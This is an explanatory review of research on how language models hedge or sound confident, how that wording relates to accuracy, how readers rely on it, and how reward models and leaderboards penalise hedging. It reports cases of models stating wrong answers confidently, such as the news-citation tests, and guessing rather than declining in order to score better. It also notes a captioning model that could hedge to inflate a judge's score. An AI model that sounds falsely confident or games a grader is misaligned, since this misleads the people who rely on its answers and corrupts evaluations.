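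Both studies support counting hedges over a whole trace, but they give little reason to treat a particular "wait" or "maybe" as a sign of doubt at that moment.

### Whether hard questions explain the link

Hedged answers could be less accurate even if a model had no information about which of its answers were wrong. For example, the model might hedge more on medical questions because doctors hedge more in the texts it was trained on, and it might also get more of those questions wrong.

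Pooling several models can have the same effect. Suppose one model hedges half its answers and gets 40% right, and another hedges a tenth and gets 80% right. For both, accuracy is the same with or without a hedge. With 100 answers from each, the combined results are:

| | First model: wrong / answers | Second model: wrong / answers | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 30 / 50 | 2 / 10 | 53% |
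| Unhedged | 30 / 50 | 18 / 90 | 34% |

The 19-point gap is not much smaller than the 24-point gap in the data from Sadi and colleagues. Differences between models are unlikely to explain the latter gap, since all five models made errors on 35–42% of the full questions. Differences between questions are a more serious concern. In their statistical model of errors, question difficulty had a standard deviation of 2.8 on the log-odds scale, so a question one standard deviation harder than average had about 16 times the odds of a wrong answer.

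One remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each question and each model its own baseline. For hedging, it has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{hedge})}{1-P(\text{hedge})}=b_0+b_1w+q+m$$

Here *w* is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, *q* is the question's tendency to draw hedged answers, and *m* is the model's tendency to hedge. The odds ratio for hedging on wrong versus right answers is *e* to the power *b*₁. Sadi and colleagues got 2.45, with a 95% interval of 1.53 to 3.93, compared with about 2.6 in the raw counts. If differences between questions and models fully explained the link between hedging and wrong answers, the adjusted ratio should have been close to 1.

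The adjustment is incomplete because this kind of regression assumes that *q* is unrelated to how often models get the question wrong, which we doubt. If models hedge more and make more errors on hard questions, some of the effect of difficulty ends up in *b*₁. Adding each question's overall error rate as another term fixes this, because *b*₁ then reflects only comparisons between answers to the same question. Sadi and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could run this version.

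*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) shows how much it can matter to account for difficulty, using the time people spent on visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. But people solve easy puzzles both faster and more often, so the difference was only about 8% when data from all the puzzles were combined. With hedging, differences in question difficulty would more likely exaggerate the link between hedging and inaccuracy than hide it.

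The same study compared right and wrong reasoning traces from several models, holding the question, the model and the length of the trace constant. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedging markers per 1,000 characters than right ones (p = 0.0007). On relational reasoning problems, hedging showed no clear difference, but wrong traces contained more repetition. Each model made only five to eight errors on those problems, so the test could easily have missed a real difference in hedging. The markers included "wait", "actually" and "hmm", which may signal a change of direction more than doubt.

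Another way to hold difficulty constant is to compare a right and a wrong answer from the same model to the same question. Each pair in which only one answer is hedged is evidence for or against a link between hedging and error. If 25 pairs have the hedge on the wrong answer and 10 have it on the right one, the odds ratio is 25/10 = 2.5.

The paired questions from Sadi and colleagues allow only a rough version of this test. They include 117 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, but in 97 of them the wrong answer was to the version of the question that lacked its subject. Any extra hedging in those answers could be a response to the missing information and unrelated to the error.

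Repeated sampling avoids that problem because the wording of the question never changes. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) drew 100 responses to each question from reasoning models. For each question, they calculated the difference in marker frequency between right and wrong responses, then averaged the differences across questions. In both models for which they published this analysis, hedges such as "perhaps" and words such as "wait" made up a larger share of the text in wrong responses.

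This is the best evidence that the link between hedging and lower accuracy isn't just due to hard questions, hard subjects or weak models. But it leaves out every question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. A model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer in all 100 responses, which is when a user would most need a warning.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the markers whether a response was right. They call its F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 promising. F1 combines precision (the share of responses called right that were right) and recall (the share of right responses that were called right). These scores mean little without the models' accuracy, because a classifier that ignored the text and called every response right would also score 0.86 if 76% of them were right, or 0.75 if 60% were.

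### What a weak signal is worth

The reason hedged answers are less accurate doesn't always matter to someone deciding which answers to check. A hedge that only marks hard questions still helps a person who has no other way to recognize them. It is much less useful to someone who already checks every medical answer because they know the model is bad at medical questions.

At the rates Sadi and colleagues found, about 443 of 1,000 such answers would be wrong and 171 would be hedged. Checking the hedged answers would find about 109 errors, compared with 76 from checking 171 answers at random. That is a real improvement, but the other 829 answers would still contain about 334 errors, and the checker would have no reason to suspect one of them more than another.

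The harm a mistake would do also matters. If checking an answer always finds any mistake, it is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake times its harm exceeds the burden of checking. At an error rate of 64%, the harm must be more than about 1.6 times the burden, and at 40%, more than about 2.5 times. The hedge therefore changes the decision only between those two ratios. Below that range, no answer is worth checking. Most serious uses are probably above it, where every answer is worth checking.

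Hedges in the reasoning traces in *SELFDOUBT* are more useful by this standard. Answers were wrong about 25% of the time after a trace with a hedge and 4% of the time after a trace without one, so the presence of a hedge changes whether an answer is worth checking when a mistake is between 4 and 26 times as bad as having to check. A developer with access to traces can therefore get more use from hedges than a user who sees only the answer.

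People may also fail to benefit from a weak signal that a program could use. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges from an AI partner in a shared task. When the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, 29 fell on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones, a precision of 69%. That is slightly better than the 64% for hedged answers in the study by Sadi and colleagues. Yet people were no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones than without hedges, because the misplaced hedges also made them doubt correct turns.

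## Testing whether a model sounds confident too often

A model uses confident wording too often when answers with that wording are right less often than readers expect from it. For example, if readers expect answers containing "definitely" to be right 95% of the time but only 80% are, the model uses "definitely" too often. Counting strengtheners and hedges isn't enough to detect overuse, because a model that uses far more strengtheners may still sound appropriately confident if it is nearly always right.

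### Strengtheners and plain statements

A model can overuse strengtheners such as "definitely" without overusing plain statements, and vice versa. Suppose a model makes 900 plain statements, of which 75% are right, and says "definitely" in 40 other answers, of which 60% are right. Readers expect 90% of the plain statements and 95% of the "definitely" answers to be right. The plain statements fall short by 15 percentage points and the "definitely" answers by 35. But the plain statements contain 135 more errors than readers expect, while the "definitely" answers contain 14 more.

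If a model sounds confident too often, deleting "definitely" from its answers wouldn't help much, because readers trust a plain statement about as much. The model has to hedge, decline to answer or get more answers right.

Before claiming that a model overuses a confident expression, a tester should check that the whole confidence interval for the accuracy of answers using it is below the probability readers take it to mean. For plain statements, the whole interval should be below the lowest probability anyone could reasonably choose for them.

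### The models of 2023

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models between June and November 2023: GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models, three sizes of Llama 2, and three versions of Claude. They asked each model 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with each of 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt was plain, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 40 asked the model to express its certainty or doubt.

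Asking only for reasoning raised the share of answers with markers from 5% to 16%, and asking for markers raised it to 65%. Excluding the plain prompt, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a hedge. About another 23% had a marker of medium strength, which Zhou and colleagues call a "weakened strengthener". Six of the nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, while the smallest Llama and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, used more hedges.

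Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge and 25% for random guessing. Duan and colleagues' phrase table gives "certain" a value of 96%, so the strengtheners overstated accuracy by about 40 points, a gap too large for any plausible phrase table to eliminate.

The other figures give a rough estimate of how often plain statements were right. Strengtheners appeared in 17% of all wrong answers, which implies that about 55% of all answers were wrong. Answers with neither a strengthener nor a hedge were therefore right about 45% of the time. That group includes answers with middling markers, so the figure for plain statements alone may differ, but the models probably overused plain statements too. This matters more to ordinary users, because 95% of the answers to the plain prompt had no marker.

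### What readers do with the wording

In Zhou and colleagues' user study, people relied on most strengtheners (89%) and plain statements (86%) but few hedges (10%). The averages hide a wide range among the phrases in between:

| Wording | People who relied on it | Value in Duan and colleagues' table |
|---|---|---|
| "It is certain it's" | 92% | 96% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% | 66% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% | 85% |
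| "I think it's" | 44% | 63% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% | 68% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% | 46% |

The two columns measure different things. A reader who thinks an answer is 68% likely to be right may still look it up, so the share of people who rely on a phrase doesn't measure its perceived confidence. The sample of 25 people also adds noise, since each person accounts for 4 percentage points, and this may be why "very likely" did worse than "likely".

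Relying on an answer can also be sensible even when its wording is misleading. In a later version of the study, people played a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing if they looked the answer up instead. At 53% accuracy, relying on Marvin gains 0.06 points on average, which is still better than looking the answer up. But someone who believes the answer is 96% likely to be right expects to gain 0.92.

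That version tested how a few badly worded answers affect later trust. People played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether Marvin had been right. For one group, Marvin always used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. For the other two groups, five of the first 20 answers broke this rule:

| Marvin's wording | Good decisions, early rounds | Good decisions, later rounds |
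|---|---|---|
| Five confident wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers | 66% | 98% |

The group with no misleading answers averaged 97% overall. People who had seen needless hedges recovered fully, but those who had seen false confidence still did worse over the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again. A few false strengtheners also made people more willing to rely on hedged answers (9%, compared with 3% in the control setting), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

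Similar things happen between people. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while speakers who hedged retained more trust.

The experiment had only 25 people per group, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones. That could also have removed some of the people Marvin misled most. Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out straight away whether an answer was right, so they may take much longer to notice that a model is overconfident.

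### Newer models

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested eight AI search tools on 200 excerpts from news articles. Each tool was asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signaled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer.

These counts show that the model sounds confident too often, even without a phrase table. Even if all 15 answers that expressed doubt were wrong, at most 66 of the other 185 were right, or 36%. No reasonable confidence value for a plain statement is that low.

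Among the other tools, Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong, while Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often.

Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content* reports an earlier test of the same kind, in which ChatGPT was partly or wholly wrong on 153 of 200 quotes and used qualifying language in seven responses. Both tests gave the tools an unusually hard task, because some publishers block their access. Both also tried each excerpt only once per tool. The tests show that ChatGPT didn't adjust its wording when it was failing, but they don't measure how often it misleads people in everyday use.

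On ordinary factual questions, overconfidence now comes mostly from plain statements. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, but raters coded only 2.1% as assertive. Unhedged answers to complete questions were right about 65% of the time, well below the average rating of 78% that readers gave a plain statement in Tao and colleagues' example.

For strengtheners, the most direct update comes from Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They put 7,494 MMLU questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in five languages, with examples that showed the models how to include markers. People then rated the wording of GPT-4o's answers as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labeled the Llama answers. "Strong" meant certain or nearly certain. In a separate study,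 bilingual readers chose whether to rely on such phrases:

| Language | Strong answers wrong: GPT-4o | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Readers who relied on strong wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 36% | 38% | 66% |
| French | 16% | 43% | 63% | 55% |
| German | 15% | 66% | 77% | 62% |
| Japanese | 15% | 53% | 70% | 79% |

GPT-4o's strong answers in English were right 89% of the time, compared with 53% for the 2023 models. Readers probably still expect slightly more than 89%. The Llama models did much worse. The smaller Llama model's strong answers in German were right 23% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options.

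The mix of markers follows the habits of each language. GPT-4o used weak markers in 59% of its Japanese answers and strong ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers. More hedging doesn't necessarily protect Japanese readers, because the same people were more willing to rely on every kind of marked answer in Japanese than in English.

Rathi and colleagues multiply the error rate by the reliance rate to estimate the risk, which for GPT-4o is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures apply only to strongly worded answers. Since 42% of GPT-4o's English answers were strongly worded, about 3% of all of them would be strongly worded, wrong and relied on. In Japanese the figure is at most 5%, because no more than 41% of answers could be strongly worded.

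Developers' own reports mostly count refusals instead of hedges. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was wrong on 12.1% of a deliberately hard set of factual questions in 12 languages and "unsure" on 55.2%. If the rest were right, it was right on about 73% of the questions it answered. That is much better than a model that never declines, but these figures don't show how confident the wrong answers sounded.

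### Whether raters taught models not to hedge

Zhou and colleagues trace the overconfidence to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage of training, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer raters will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the language model should learn to avoid them.

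Across four sets of preference data, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly rarer in the preferred texts (2.72% against 2.95%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener, and they chose text with a hedge 9% less often than plain text. The raters therefore preferred text without markers to text that expressed either certainty or uncertainty.

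The differences are small and don't prove that raters were biased. Hedged answers are less accurate on average, so a rater who always picked the better answer would also reject hedged answers more often.

Testing a reward model avoids this problem, because the researcher can change the wording and keep everything else the same. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, paired with replies that used phrases such as "I think it's". The model's average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for replies with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) and −1.86 for replies with hedges.

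Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones on math, general knowledge and reasoning questions. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". A good reward model should prefer a hedged right answer to a plain wrong one. But hedging the right answer made every model less likely to choose it. The last column gives the drop after a correction described below:

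| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the right answer is hedged | Drop after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the unhedged wrong answer scored higher than the hedged right one more than half the time. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the unhedged one higher, although AllenAI's scored the hedged one higher 63% of the time on one question set. The older model's smaller penalty for hedging is only weak evidence that it is better, because it could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

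To correct the bias, Fein and colleagues found the pattern of activity inside the reward models that distinguishes hedged answers from plain ones, and subtracted it. This nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging without lowering the models' average accuracy on a standard test, so developers could use the same method to remove much of the bias.

Language models that grade answers have a similar bias. *EMBER*, the test set in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), gives a judge model a question, the correct answer and a reply to mark. When correct replies from GPT-4 contained hedges, GPT-4o's accuracy in marking them fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy instead rose by two points. In another comparison, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those from GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% after the researchers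 added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

People did much better on the marking task. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain replies and 87.0% for hedged ones. The small difference is evidence against a general human dislike of hedges, but these people could see the correct answer. Someone comparing two answers without it may reasonably take a hedge as a sign that the hedged answer is worse.

How strongly a reward model favors hedged answers seems to depend on its training examples. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer had more hedges, and the correlation between its preference and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer, so the model may have learned to reward length as well.

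### Imitation and guessing

A model could also sound confident because it learned from text that sounds confident. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in four datasets used to teach models to follow instructions. Strengtheners outnumbered hedges in every dataset except Tülu 3, though most markers in three of the four were neutral or ambiguous. They also found that markers common in their collections of text tended to be common in models' answers, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53.

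Training text can also lead a model to hedge. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes the Mythos Preview system card on the model's excessive hedging when people ask about its experiences. Anthropic looked for the training examples that most influenced these replies and often found material about uncertainty over whether models are conscious.

Confident wording should increase during RLHF if the reward is responsible, but earlier, when the model learns from written examples, if imitation is. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models from successive stages. The original model and the one trained on written examples used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners than hedges. That favors the reward explanation, although the three models may have differed in other ways. Zhou and colleagues also compared Llama 2 models, but that comparison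 can't show which explanation is right, because the chat versions had been through both kinds of training.

The reward scores also fit how models use markers. Plain statements scored highest, which would explain why models rarely use markers unless asked to. When asked, a model has to use either a strengthener or a hedge, and the strengthener scores higher.

A direct test would be to train four copies of one model, two on examples with suitable hedges and two on the same examples with the hedges removed. Within each pair, one copy would then train with an ordinary reward model and the other with a corrected one like Fein and colleagues'. If the reward is the main cause, correcting it should increase hedging on wrong answers whichever examples the model learned from. If imitation matters more, changing the examples should make a larger difference than correcting the reward. Fein and colleagues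 did not test whether language models pick up the bias from their reward models, so this step in the argument is still uncertain.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) proposes a third cause. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy alone, so guessing earns a better score than declining to answer. On SimpleQA, o4-mini declined 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It would rank lower on accuracy despite making about a third as many errors.

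This explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they leave out hedges. A grader who counts only right answers gives "I think it's Nouakchott" the same credit as "It's Nouakchott". A model would lose points for hedging a guess only if the grader also marked down hedges, as many of the judge models did.

### When more hedging would be worse

Checking hedged answers takes readers time. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people looked up about 90% of hedged answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and hedges them all. At that rate, readers look up 900. If 60% of the answers are right, they find 360 errors, or one for every 2.5 answers they check. If 95% are right, they find only 45 errors, or one in 20. Readers would soon stop checking, and the hedges would no longer protect them from the remaining errors.

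In the early rounds of the trust experiment, people made worse decisions when Marvin hedged right answers (66%) than when it was confident about wrong ones (76%), but the harm from false confidence lasted longer.

Rewarding hedges carelessly can also teach a model to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against hedging captions to get better scores from an AI judge. Each caption can include some hedges without penalty, with more allowed in longer captions, so that the model can still express occasional doubt. Each hedge beyond that limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value.

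A model can also stop overusing plain statements by becoming more accurate, without hedging more. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that 12.7% of o3's factual claims in real ChatGPT conversations were incorrect when it could search the web, compared with 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking. If both models made every claim as a plain statement, and readers expected such statements to be right 95% of the time, o3 would fall about 8 percentage points short and gpt-5-thinking would meet the expectation.

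But that 4.5% is an average over all the questions people ask. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 46% right of the obscure SimpleQA questions it answered, so unhedged wording that suits everyday questions could be badly overconfident on hard ones.
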